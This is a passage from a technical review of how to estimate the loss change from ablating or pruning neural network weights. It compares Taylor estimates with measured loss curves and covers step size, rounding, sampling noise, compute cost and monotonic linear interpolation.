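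They kept the steps small in two ways. They split the removal into as many as 140 rounds, recomputing the derivatives before each, and they added a penalty ½λθₖ² to each score. The penalty discourages removing large weights and turns every criterion into magnitude pruning when λ is large.

Removing the weights over multiple rounds raised the loss much less than removing them all at once. With a single round and no penalty, Optimal Brain Damage diverged on all five seeds. The penalty helped mainly on CIFAR-10, and the paper suggests this is because VGG11 is so large that each round removes many weights even when there are 140 rounds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over the seeds, of the change in training loss after 140 rounds with the best λ for each criterion.

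| Network | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 2.02 ± 0.10 | 1.83 ± 0.11 | 1.17 ± 0.03 | 1.05 ± 0.04 |
| VGG11 | 1.84 ± 0.44 | 0.89 ± 0.24 | 0.90 ± 0.21 | 0.86 ± 0.22 |
| PreActResNet18 | 2.23 ± 0.14 | 1.95 ± 0.46 | 1.36 ± 0.18 | 1.22 ± 0.31 |

For scale, guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.30. The linear and quadratic criteria cause 39% to 53% less damage than magnitude pruning, but the damage is still large.

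The linear criterion does nearly as well as the quadratic one. The difference is within the spread between seeds on the two CIFAR-10 networks, and small but clear on MNIST. Curvature may still matter for predicting an ablation effect, because the quadratic criterion used only the diagonal of the Hessian, which leaves out interactions between weights removed in the same round, and the second-order term matters less over 140 short steps than over one long step. Optimal Brain Damage falls behind on two of the networks, probably because it ignores the gradient, which is no longer zero once the first round of pruning has moved the weights away from the minimum.

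Recomputing the derivatives after each round follows a path in short segments, like dividing the interpolation line into steps. In the two-weight network, the saliency of w₂ at (1, 1) is 0.5, which equals the true increase in loss from removing it. Removing w₂ leads to (1, 0), where all derivatives with respect to w₁ are zero, so the saliency of w₁ is also zero. The total is 0.5, which is the true effect of removing both weights. Both second-order estimates from (1, 1) were too high.

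Pruning in rounds sets some of the weights to be removed to zero while the rest keep their full values, whereas on the interpolation line they all shrink together. Each weight moves in only one round, so the displacements of different rounds are at right angles and their squared lengths add up to ‖δ‖². If n rounds have equal length, each has length ‖δ‖/√n. Applying the bound M‖δ‖³/6 to each round, with the round's length in place of ‖δ‖, gives a total error bound of M‖δ‖³/(6√n) for the summed Taylor estimate, even with the full Hessian. Pruning in 140 rounds therefore lowers the bound by a factor of about 12, while taking 140 equal steps along the straight line would lower it by a factor of 19,600.

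For a given number of rounds, the total bound is lowest when all the rounds have the same length. Removing the same number of weights in every round makes the later rounds longer, because the remaining weights tend to be larger. In the same experiments, a schedule that removed fewer weights in each successive round kept the lengths more even and reached the same loss with roughly a tenth of the rounds, which is consistent with the bound.

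Retraining removed most of these differences. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, one epoch of retraining eliminated the quadratic criterion's advantage over magnitude pruning in training loss. The rank correlation between the change in loss after pruning and the validation error after retraining was 0.67 on MNIST, but only 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for PreActResNet18. A more accurate loss estimate may therefore be of little help to someone compressing a network. An experimenter who ablates weights to learn what they do doesn't retrain, so any error in the estimate carries over into the conclusion.

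### Comparison with brute-force removal

In a small network, one can measure the effect of each removal instead of estimating it. Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017), in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, switched off one neuron at a time, which is equivalent to setting all its outgoing weights to zero, and recorded the change in error on validation data. They then compared this ranking of neurons with rankings from first- and second-order Taylor estimates. Most of their tests used 5,000 MNIST images and networks of 100 neurons, in one layer or two.

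They first ranked the neurons once and removed them in that order. All three rankings did badly, including the one from measured effects, and the error rose as soon as neurons were removed. The Taylor approximation can't explain why the measured ranking failed. Each measurement describes removing one neuron from an otherwise intact network, so it stops being valid once other neurons are gone.

When Sharma and colleagues remeasured and reranked the neurons after every removal, the brute-force method could remove almost 60% of the neurons in the one-layer network and up to 40% in the two-layer network without a major drop in performance. Both Taylor rankings did worse, though the second-order ranking was consistently better than the first-order one on MNIST. On two simple shape-recognition tasks, the second-order ranking came close to brute force until its performance broke down.

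The gap between the Taylor and brute-force rankings was widest on a network of 100 neurons trained to compute the cosine function. Brute force removed 90% of the neurons with little or no increase in error, whereas the first-order ranking worked well only up to about the 40th neuron and the second-order ranking until just past the 50th. In a smaller cosine network of 20 neurons, error rose sharply under the second-order ranking, but the rise vanished after the sixth removal. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to a group of neurons that had cancelled one another out, so error rose when only some of them were removed and fell again once all of them were gone.

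Comparing Taylor estimates with the measured loss for every possible removal is practical only for small networks. Pruning 100 neurons one at a time, and measuring the loss without each remaining neuron before every removal, takes about 5,000 runs through the validation data. Doing the same for the individual weights of a language model would take trillions of runs or more.

### Pruning language models

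Van der Ouderaa and colleagues extended Optimal Brain Surgeon to language models with up to 13 billion weights. They use a Kronecker-factored approximation (K-FAC), which approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. This makes the inverse in the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas practical to compute. To keep each step small, they too prune in rounds and re-estimate the curvature after each one, using 40 rounds to remove half the weights.

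Their main test removes whole rows and columns of weight matrices, which is much coarser than deleting scattered weights. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, which scores 5.12 before pruning. The method in the middle column uses the same K-FAC curvature and also prunes in rounds, but it ignores interactions and leaves the surviving weights unchanged.

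| Weights kept | Magnitude | K-FAC, no compensation | LLM Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36,746 | 5.48 | 5.25 |
| 80% | 347,960 | 9.14 | 6.18 |
| 70% | 41,373 | 15.43 | 7.83 |
| 50% | not given | 46.64 | 15.38 |

Curvature clearly helps in choosing which rows and columns to remove, and compensation helps more as more weights are removed. Even so, removing half the weights with the best method raises the cross-entropy by 1.1 nats.

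Removing scattered individual weights by curvature score, without adjusting the remaining weights to compensate, sometimes failed completely. In the 2.7-billion-weight OPT model, removing the 10% of weights with the lowest K-FAC scores gave a perplexity of 12.09, slightly below the intact model's 12.47. Removing 20% raised it to 130,220, while at 20% magnitude pruning gave 13.18 and LLM Surgeon 12.14. The paper's results table lists these K-FAC runs as single-round, but its text gives five rounds for this kind of pruning. LLM Surgeon also uses a different curvature approximation and adjusts the remaining weights, so the comparison can't show which difference kept its perplexity low.

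After a few dozen rounds, more rounds changed little. When van der Ouderaa and colleagues removed half of a 1.3-billion-weight OPT model by deleting whole rows and columns, the perplexity was 23.32 with 30 rounds, 22.95 with 40 and 22.68 with 50. All these perplexities reflect both the choice of weights to remove and the compensation, and they don't measure the error of any predicted rise in loss.

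### Effectiveness and helpfulness

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic compared Taylor estimates with measured loss for the removal of single weights. They studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, which they rewrote so that every pair of units has its own "virtual weight" describing the direct effect of one on the other. The units are input tokens, positions, output tokens, and features that a separately trained network found in the transformer's middle layer. The rewritten model has about 331 million virtual weights. Each is a product of the original weight matrices, so removing one doesn't correspond to any edit of the original weights.

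They score each virtual weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the measured average change in loss when they remove it (an ablation effect). Its effectiveness is a second-order estimate of the KL divergence from removing it, ½E[aᵀFa], where a lists the weight's contributions to the output scores (logits) and F is the Fisher information matrix of the output probabilities.

For a virtual weight that acts directly on one output token, the paper derives the ablation effect exactly. Suppose the weight adds x to that token's logit and the model gives the token probability p. Removing the weight changes the loss at that position by

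Δℓ = log(1 − p(1 − e^(−x))) + cx

where c is 1 if the token is the correct one and 0 otherwise. Expanding this to second order in x gives

Δℓ ≈ (c − p)x + ½p(1 − p)x²

A weight's effectiveness is the average of the last term. It omits the first-order term, which can be positive or negative and usually determines whether a weak weight helps or harms.

Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 virtual weights across the whole range of effectiveness and measured the helpfulness of each on a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. The middle of the range contained both helpful and harmful weights, and the top contained only helpful ones. In each of the six families of virtual weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A large estimate was therefore good evidence that a weight mattered, but a middling one didn't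 show whether the weight helped or harmed.

Removing many virtual weights at once did far less damage when the least effective were removed first than when weights were removed in order of size. The published cutoffs also allow a rough test of the estimates. Every removed weight scores below the cutoff, so multiplying the number of weights in each band by the highest score in that band gives an upper limit on the sum of their individual estimates.

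| Virtual weights removed | Highest effectiveness removed | Ceiling on the summed estimates (nats) | Measured rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0014 | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.012 | 0.0107 |
| 85% | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.052 | 0.0702 |

At 45% and 70%, the measured rise is below the ceiling, so the estimates could be right or too high. At 85%, the loss rises by at least a third more than the sum of the individual estimates. A likely reason is that the sum leaves out interactions between the removed weights. The comparison isn't exact because effectiveness estimates a divergence, while the last column gives a measured loss.

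### Rankings and magnitudes

One defence of Taylor estimates is that pruning only needs to rank the weights in the right order. If every estimate were too low by the same factor, the method would still delete the right weights. For Llama 2 and the virtual weights, derivative-based rankings did much better than rankings by size, which supports this defence.

Taylor estimates can rank weights wrongly when their errors differ from weight to weight. Suppose a network contained a saturated weight, with a true effect of 0.69 and a second-order estimate of 0.059, and an ordinary weight whose true effect and estimate are both 0.5. Ranking by the estimates would delete the saturated weight first, although its removal does more damage. The collapse of the OPT model shows that a ranking based on curvature can perform far worse than one that uses no derivatives. Even a correct ranking doesn't support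 claims about the size of an effect, such as that a component accounts for a tenth of the model's performance or has no effect.

Removing parts of a weight matrix with low average curvature can also have large effects on particular examples. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes an edit that uses K-FAC to find the parts with low curvature, averaged over many training examples, and sets them to zero. A second-order estimate would predict little change in the average loss. In the edited language models, accuracy on pure memorization tasks fell to between 3% and 16% of its original level, while logical reasoning stayed intact or improved slightly.

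Goodfire also edited an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its examples. After the edit, the share of those labels it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on validation data rose from 67% to 71.7%. These scores can't test a prediction that average loss changes only slightly, because a few examples can change completely without moving the average much, and accuracy doesn't measure how much the loss changed.

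### Measurements between the endpoints

Most of these experiments measured the loss only after weights were completely removed. Laurent and colleagues plotted the loss after each of 14 pruning rounds, and van der Ouderaa and colleagues report perplexity at several intermediate sizes, but those points lie on a path that changes direction with successive deletions, not on the straight line from the intact network to the final one.

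Duersch, Catanach and colleagues (2024), in *Curvature in the Looking-Glass*, measured how the gradient changes with distance, but they perturbed weights rather than removing them. They moved every weight of ResNet18, an image classifier, up or down at random by 0.002 and then by 0.004, and compared the squared changes in the gradient. If the Hessian determines the change, doubling the distance doubles the change in the gradient and quadruples its square, a power law with exponent 2. The measured exponent was 2 in the final layer, which no ReLU follows, but below 2 in the parts of the network followed by ReLU units. No low-order Taylor series can produce an exponent below 2.

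Duersch and colleagues attribute the low exponents to the many kinks that a step crosses. If each kink changes the gradient by a random amount, the changes partly cancel, and the square of the total change grows in proportion to distance instead of distance squared. The resulting change in loss grows as distance to the power 3/2, so for small steps it can exceed the Hessian's contribution, which grows as distance squared. The single ReLU unit considered earlier gave a square because its kinks all bent the output in the same direction. The exponents are evidence about gradients, while the 3/2 power for the loss comes from a theoretical bound that treats the weights as independent.

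Sharma and colleagues came closest to measuring loss curves for ablation. They multiplied a neuron's output by factors ranging from 0, which turns the neuron off, through 1, which leaves it intact, to higher values that increase its influence. Multiplying the output has the same effect as multiplying the outgoing weights, so from 0 to 1 each plot is a loss curve for partial ablation, with the ablated network on the left. The curve stayed flat for some neurons even at four times the normal output, but rose steeply beyond 1 for others. They judged from the plots that the curves were too complex for a straight line or a parabola to fit, but did not report how large the error would be.

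The exact formula for virtual weights gives such curves without running the model again. Removing a fraction α of the weight replaces x with αx. For example, a weight might lower the logit of a wrong token by 5 at a position where the intact model gives that token a probability of 0.01. Removing half of this weight raises the loss by 0.11, and removing all of it raises the loss by 0.91. The second-order estimate for full removal is 0.17.

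## Choosing the points: step size, noise and cost

Few ablations have an exact formula for the loss curve. For the rest, an experimenter has to run the network at chosen values of α. The choice affects what the experimenter can learn from the curve and how much computation the measurement takes.

### Slope and curvature from a few losses

A finite difference estimates a derivative from loss values at separate points. The central-difference formulas use one point on each side of α, at distance h:

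L′(α) ≈ [L(α + h) − L(α − h)] / 2h

L″(α) ≈ [L(α + h) − 2L(α) + L(α − h)] / h²

Both need only forward passes, which run the network on data without computing gradients. At α = 0 they require the loss at α = −h, slightly beyond the intact weights. If the ablation removes a component, the network at that point has the component at 1 + h times its normal size and is no harder to run than any other mixture.

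The choice of h involves a trade-off, because the error of a finite difference has two parts, as Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, explain. Truncation error comes from the Taylor terms that the formula ignores. For the curvature, adding the expansions of L(α + h) and L(α − h) cancels the odd-order terms and leaves

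[L(α + h) − 2L(α) + L(α − h)] / h² = L″(α) + h²L⁗(α)/12 + smaller terms

so if M is the size of the fourth derivative, the truncation error is about h²M/12. Evaluation error comes from inaccuracy in the losses themselves. If each loss can be wrong by up to e, the top of the fraction can be wrong by e + 2e + e = 4e, and the curvature by 4e/h². The total error is then at most about

h²M/12 + 4e/h²

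The first term grows with h and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives hM/6 = 8e/h³, so the best step is

h = (48e/M)^¼

At this step the two parts are equal and add up to 2√(eM/3).

If M = 1 and e = 2 × 10⁻⁷, the best h is about 0.06 and the curvature is accurate to about 0.0005. If e = 0.01 instead, the best h is about 0.83, which is most of the length of the line, and the error can reach 0.12. An estimate with such a large step hardly describes the curvature at a point, because the central difference is exactly a weighted average of L″ between α − h and α + h, with the most weight in the middle. For h = 0.83 this interval is 1.66 wide, and for an estimate at α = 0 the two outer runs multiply the component by 1.83 and 0.17.

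The slope is less sensitive to evaluation error, because its formula divides by h instead of h². If M₃ is the size of the third derivative, the best step is (3e/M₃)^⅓. For M₃ = 1 and e = 0.01, the best step is 0.31, and the error in the slope is at most 0.05.

The trade-off is easy to check on the two-weight network with loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)². Along the line from w₁ = w₂ = 1 to w₁ = w₂ = 0, the loss is 2α² − 2α³ + ½α⁴. Its curvature at α = 0 is 4. Its fourth derivative is 12 everywhere, so the central-difference estimate of the curvature has a truncation error of exactly h².

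| h | Truncation error | Evaluation error, e = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Evaluation error, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 400 |
| 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00008 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.000004 | 0.20 |

A step of 0.03 gives the curvature to within 0.002 when the losses are accurate. If the losses have errors of 0.01, the same step can give a curvature that is ten times too large or has the wrong sign, and even the best step can leave an error of 10%.

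On a real network M is unknown, and it can vary along the line. Shi and colleagues therefore search for h directly. Their method takes a combination of losses that would be zero if the ignored Taylor term were zero, and divides it by the largest value that evaluation error alone could produce. For the curvature, one such ratio is

|L(α − 2h) − 4L(α − h) + 6L(α) − 4L(α + h) + L(α + 2h)| / 16e

A ratio near or below 1 means noise dominates and h should increase, while a very large ratio means h should decrease. Shi and colleagues accept any ratio between 1.5 and 6 for their simplest formula. Without noise, the ratio above is about Mh⁴/16e, which equals 3 at the best step.

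The formula for the best step assumes a smooth curve, so it doesn't cover the kinks that ReLU units cause. The central difference includes any change of slope between α − h and α + h, whether from smooth bending or a kink. In a ReLU network, the central difference may therefore differ from δᵀHδ, which leaves out the kinks, even when both calculations are accurate.

### Rounding in low-precision arithmetic

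The two values of e above correspond roughly to the number formats FP32 and BF16. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, stores 23 binary digits after the leading 1. Between 2 and 4, a typical range for a language model's cross-entropy, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding changes a loss by at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, stores seven digits after the leading 1. Its numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.016 apart, so rounding can change a loss by 0.008. If software returns the average loss in BF16, e is close to 0.01 however many tokens went into the average. Converting the output scores to FP32 before computing the cross-entropy, and adding up the losses in FP32 or a more precise format, removes this particular error.

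Rounding inside the network is still a source of error. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of inputs the hardware processes together). The models always chose the most likely next token, so the setup would not have mattered in exact arithmetic. But the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve setups in BF16, and zero in FP32. Rounding has a larger effect on generated text because one changed token alters everything after it. A loss curve scores fixed text, which avoids this amplification, but the probabilities still contain small errors.

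The errors depend on the setup because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that software may split a sum differently for different batch shapes. Every point on a loss curve should therefore use the same batches on the same hardware. This removes differences caused by the setup, but each mixture of weights still produces its own rounding errors. Running one point twice in an identical setup may return exactly the same number, which makes e look like zero. A better estimate of e comes from measuring the loss at several values of α very close together and seeing how far the losses scatter around a smooth curve.

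Low precision also affects the weights. Suppose an experimenter ablates a component by scaling its weights to zero and stores each mixture in BF16. At α = 0.001 every weight should shrink by 0.1%, but neighbouring BF16 numbers differ by at least 0.39%, so every weight rounds back to its original value. At α = 0.01 the intended change is 1%, and rounding can move a weight by up to 0.4% of its size. On a fine grid, the plotted losses may then show steps caused by rounding rather than by the network's behaviour.

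Yuan and colleagues recommend storing weights in 16 bits to save memory and doing all calculations in FP32. For interpolation, this works only if the software also mixes the weights in FP32 and keeps the result in that format. The two endpoints can stay in 16 bits, and the software can mix their layers one at a time, as it needs them.

### The same data at every point

Each point on a loss curve is an average over a sample of texts, so a different sample would give a slightly different curve. If the loss has standard deviation σ across texts, the average over n texts has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of σ/√n. With σ = 1 nat and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.01 nats. The e = 0.01 column above therefore applies to an experimenter who draws new texts at every α, even if the arithmetic is exact.

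Using the same texts at every point removes most of this noise. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the losses on text i at two points of the line, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between them across texts. (This ρ is unrelated to the one that limited changes in curvature.) The variance of one difference bᵢ − aᵢ is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

and the variance of the average difference over n independent texts is

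2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With fresh text at each point, ρ is zero. With the same text it is usually close to 1, because a passage that is hard for the intact network is also hard for a slightly altered one. In the example with 10,000 texts, the standard error of the difference is 0.014 with fresh text. With the same text, it falls to 0.0014 if ρ = 0.99 and to 0.00014 if ρ = 0.9999. Reaching 0.0014 with fresh text would take a hundred times as much text.

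With pairing, only rounding limits how small h can be; sampling noise does not. Each text has its own smooth loss curve, so near the intact weights the difference bᵢ − aᵢ shrinks in proportion to the distance between the points, and dividing by that distance doesn't inflate the noise. Likewise, the sampling error of the curvature estimate stays at about the standard deviation of curvature between texts divided by √n, however small h is.

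The benefit of pairing depends on how similar the two networks are. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares different language models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that solve about half the problems, pairing the results by problem reduces the standard error of the difference in accuracy from 6 to 4 percentage points. Neighbouring points on an interpolation line should be far more alike than two separately trained models, whose answers are also partly random. But the correlation may fall considerably towards the ablated end, so the standard error should come from the measured differences at each α rather than from a single ρ for the whole line.

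A smooth curve can still have a large sampling error. All its points are measured on the same texts, so another sample could shift or bend the whole curve without making it rougher. Wang makes a similar point about training curves, which don't show how much the choice of questions matters because the model is tested on the same questions each time. For a loss curve, the experimenter can compute L(α) − L(0) for each text and plot the standard error of the average as a band. Losses on tokens from the same document are correlated, so the sample size in the standard error should be the number of documents, not tokens.

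Very small effects need a lot of data to measure, even with pairing. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that the change in loss from removing one virtual weight typically varied around zero between batches of 16,384 tokens, even for weights whose average effect over a billion tokens was clearly positive.

### Peaks between the grid points

K evenly spaced points that include both ends are 1/(K − 1) apart. With 11 points the spacing is 0.1, so the measurements miss a rise in loss confined to α between 0.42 and 0.48. If a peak of width 0.06 is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, there is a 60% chance that one of the points falls inside it, and the loss measured there may be well below the peak's maximum.

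How much a grid can miss depends on the curvature. If |L″| is at most C between two neighbouring points a distance s apart, the curve stays within Cs²/8 of the straight segment joining them. In the saturated model, where the curvature reaches 9 at the ablated end, this bound is about 0.07 for a spacing of 0.25 and 0.011 for a spacing of 0.1. A peak that rises 0.1 nats within 0.02 of its centre would need a curvature of around −500. Such a peak is unlikely on a line where the loss otherwise changes slowly, but the grid values alone can't rule it out.

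A simple way to refine the grid is to measure the loss at the midpoint of each interval and compare it with the average loss at the interval's ends. If the two differ by more than a tolerance, the interval is split in half and the test is repeated on each half. For the saturated model, starting from α = 0, 0.5 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.02, the left half passes the test at its first midpoint. The right half, where the loss climbs from 0.05 to 0.69, needs points 1/16 apart. The whole curve takes 11 runs, compared with 17 for a uniform grid with that spacing.

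This rule can stop too early if a peak lies entirely between the first few points. Checking a few randomly chosen lines with a much finer uniform grid, on a small amount of data, gives some protection. If those lines have no narrow peaks, the coarse grid is probably adequate for similar lines.

Some experiments need extra points near the ends. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, interpolated between pairs of trained image classifiers after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other. They used 25 evenly spaced points, about 0.042 apart, and found that accuracy rose slightly near both ends before falling towards the middle. For one network width, the best position in separate experiments on the training data was α = 0.0075, less than a fifth of the way to the first interior grid point. Test accuracy there was 0.12 percentage points higher on average.

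Their results also show that picking the highest value on a noisy curve can exaggerate the gain. On lines from a trained network in a random direction, accuracy at that fixed position changed by −0.01 points on average. When Kiss and colleagues instead used the test data to pick the best position on each line, accuracy appeared to rise by 0.035 points. Measuring more positions makes a high value more likely to occur by chance, so refining a grid can increase this bias. An experimenter can avoid it by locating the peak on one part of the data and measuring its height on another.

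Finding where the loss first rises by a given amount doesn't require a full grid. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) measure how far the weights can move along a training update before the loss exceeds its starting value. They double or halve the distance until they have points on both sides of the crossing, then repeatedly test the midpoint. With a reasonable starting guess, this takes five or six forward passes. If an ablation's endpoint is already above the chosen level, four midpoint tests locate a crossing to within 1/16 of the line, whereas a uniform grid with that spacing needs 15 interior points. If the loss rises, dips and rises again, the search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the first.

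### What a curve costs

In a network whose weights mostly belong to large matrices, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token. A forward pass through N weights therefore takes about 2N operations per token. Computing the gradient adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations because it needs derivatives for both the internal signals and the weights. The total is about 6N. (These counts leave out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text.)

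One gradient pass covers every component, but a curve with K points takes K forward passes per component. With 10,000 components, 10 points per curve and one million tokens per point, the network has to process 10¹¹ tokens. A forward pass takes 2N operations per token, where N is the number of weights, so the curves take 2N × 10¹¹ operations. That is about 33,000 times the 6N × 10⁶ operations needed for one gradient pass over the million tokens. On hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, the gradient of a 67-million-weight model would take about four seconds and the curves about 37 hours. For a 7-billion-weight model, the gradient would take seven minutes and the curves over five months.

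A Hessian-vector product Hδ gives the exact curvature at the intact weights along a single direction δ. Software computes it by differentiating the gradient calculation along δ, which takes roughly two to three times the arithmetic of the gradient. The table compares the methods for 10,000 components.

| Measurement | Operations per token | Components covered | Cost for 10,000 components, in gradient passes |
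|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6N | all | 1 |
| Central-difference curvature at α = 0 | 4N | one | 6,700 |
| Hessian-vector product | 12N to 18N | one | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| Ten-point curve | 20N | one | 33,000 |

The central difference counts as two runs per component because all components share the run at α = 0. A ten-point curve takes little more compute than a Hessian-vector product and also shows the loss far from the intact weights. However, the product Hδ describes how the component interacts with every other weight near α = 0, which a single loss curve does not show.

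Besides the extra arithmetic, second derivatives can require slower code because, as Kalra and colleagues point out, the fast attention routines in modern language-model software often can't compute them. Finding the largest curvature over all directions takes many products in sequence, sometimes hundreds, and most studies that do this have used networks of about 10 million weights. Kalra and colleagues measured their substitute for curvature on a language model with 7 billion weights, using only forward passes.

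Loss curves can also be measured with less computation. They share the run at α = 0, so a ten-point curve needs only nine new runs. If a component lies in a late layer, the signals entering that layer don't depend on α, so the experimenter can store them once and rerun only that layer and the ones after it. For components spread evenly through the network, this cuts the arithmetic roughly in half on average. Pairing reduces the number of tokens needed for a given accuracy.

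Batch normalization adds computation. Lucas and colleagues refreshed its running averages at every point by running a full epoch, one pass through the training data. With 50 steps, each curve needed 50 extra epochs of forward passes, about as much arithmetic as 17 epochs of training. Measuring the loss took further passes. Most language models don't need this refresh because they normalize each token's signals using only that token's current values.

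### Screening before measuring

Full curves for thousands of components are rarely necessary. Intermediate points matter most when the loss does not follow a parabola, and a check that takes little compute can find many of those cases.

Skipping every component with a small Taylor estimate would miss the saturated weight, the flat direction and the ReLU unit. A safer screen takes the slope at α = 0 from the gradient, measures the losses at the two ends and fits the parabola that matches all three. This parabola predicts a loss at the midpoint of

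¾L(0) + ¼L(1) + ¼L′(0)

and one more run tests the prediction. The earlier examples, all with the halved squared error except for the saturated model, give these values:

| Example | Predicted loss at α = 0.5 | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only w₂ removed | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Both weights removed | 0.125 | 0.281 |
| Saturated probability | 0.179 | 0.049 |
| Flat direction | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| ReLU unit | 0.125 | 0 |

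The first curve is the only parabola and the only one that passes. A curve that isn't a parabola can also pass if it happens to cross the fitted parabola at the midpoint, so the screen also needs an occasional check against full curves.

The whole procedure for 10,000 components could run as follows.

1. Choose the smallest change in loss, ε, that would matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* offers one yardstick: take the model's total advantage over guessing evenly among all tokens, 4.94 nats in that case, and divide it by the number of parts. For 10,000 components this would be about 0.0005 nats.
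2. Compute the gradient on a sample of perhaps 100,000 tokens, and from it the slope gᵀδ for every component. Keep the slope for each batch separately, for use in step 4.
3. Run the network on the same tokens at α = 1 and α = 0.5 for each component, and subtract the predicted midpoint loss from the measured one.
4. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for this gap from its variation between batches. If the interval lies entirely within ±ε, accept the parabola. If it lies entirely outside, measure the curve. If it overlaps the limit, add data. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the same rule to separate weights with practically no effect from weights whose effect is still uncertain.
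5. For the doubtful components, measure the curve on more data, starting with a coarse grid and splitting the intervals that fail the midpoint test.
6. Measure full curves for a random sample of the accepted components as well. With 10,000 intervals at 95% confidence, about 500 will miss the true gap by chance, and the random sample shows how often such misses, or coincidental passes, hide an important departure from the parabola.

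Suppose the screen flags 500 components as doubtful, and the experimenter measures ten-point curves on a million tokens for these and 100 of the accepted ones. The screening runs take about as much compute as 670 gradient passes over a million tokens, and the curves take about as much as 2,000. Together they use 8% of the compute needed to measure every curve in full.

For networks with hundreds of millions of parts, even two runs per part are too many. Turner and colleagues scored all their virtual weights in one pass over about 537 million tokens, but measured the effect of removal only for a random sample of 7,765. A similar sample of loss curves would show how often the parabola fails across the network, but would not identify every weight where this happens.

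## Does the loss fall steadily from initial to trained weights?

Researchers have most often studied loss curves that run from a network's random initial weights, at α = 0, to its trained weights, at α = 1. They wanted to learn about training, but the same curves read in reverse also show the effect of resetting every weight.

### Monotonic linear interpolation

A network has the property of monotonic linear interpolation if the loss never rises on this line, so that L(α₁) ≥ L(α₂) whenever α₁ < α₂. Because this definition does not distinguish a tiny bump from a large one, Lucas and colleagues also measure the largest rise. They call a line Δ-monotonic if L(α₂) − L(α₁) < Δ for every α₁ < α₂, and they look for the smallest such Δ. One can find it on a grid by moving from α = 0 to α = 1, tracking the lowest loss so far, and recording the largest amount by which the current loss exceeds it.

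The smallest Δ differs from the barrier, which measures height above the chord. A curve that stays at 2.3 until α = 0.9 and then drops to zero has a barrier of about 2.07, but its smallest Δ is zero. A curve that falls from 2 to 0.5, rises to 1 and ends at zero has a smallest Δ of 0.5, although it never exceeds its starting value. Frankle, and later Vlaar and Frankle, use "barrier" for any rise in loss, which is closer to Δ.

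For the network y = w₁w₂x with loss (1 − w₁w₂)², the smallest Δ depends on the size of the initial weights. On the line from (−0.5, −0.5) to (1, 1), the product w₁w₂ shrinks from 0.25 to 0 before it grows to 1. The loss rises from 0.56 to 1 and then falls to 0, so the smallest Δ is 0.44. From (−0.1, −0.1), the loss only rises from 0.98 to 1, so the smallest Δ is 0.02. (Gradient descent from either point would lead to (−1, −1), so (1, 1) is a solution from a different training run.) When the initial weights are small, the output is already close to zero, so passing through zero can't raise the loss much.

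### Early results and their limits

Goodfellow and colleagues tested seven models, including image classifiers, a generative model and an LSTM (a type of network that reads text one word at a time). To check for small bumps between grid points, they measured the loss of one MNIST digit classifier at 200 points along the whole line, 200 more in the first hundredth and another 200 in the last hundredth, and found no bumps. From results like these, they concluded that the tasks on which training succeeds "are relatively easy to optimize".

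The loss curves for two of their models had obstacles. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 had a wide, shallow rise near the initial weights, which they thought might come from initial weights that were too large, as in the two-weight example above. The generative model had a separate dip at high loss partway along the line, but the training path went around the dip. They also pointed out that they had only studied networks that perform very well. Their results therefore can't show whether training avoids obstacles in general or works well only where there are none.

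Knowing that a smooth downhill line exists also helps little during training, because its direction depends on the trained weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that finding a good direction in so many dimensions is difficult, but thought it much easier than getting around complicated obstacles.

By 2020, researchers were training much larger networks. In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle measured test loss at 100 points on each line for four image classifiers, with three random seeds each. A small fully connected network on MNIST behaved as Goodfellow and colleagues had described. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line, and the error rate was no better than random guessing until close to the trained weights. For the largest network,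 a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, the loss didn't fall at any measured point before α = 1.

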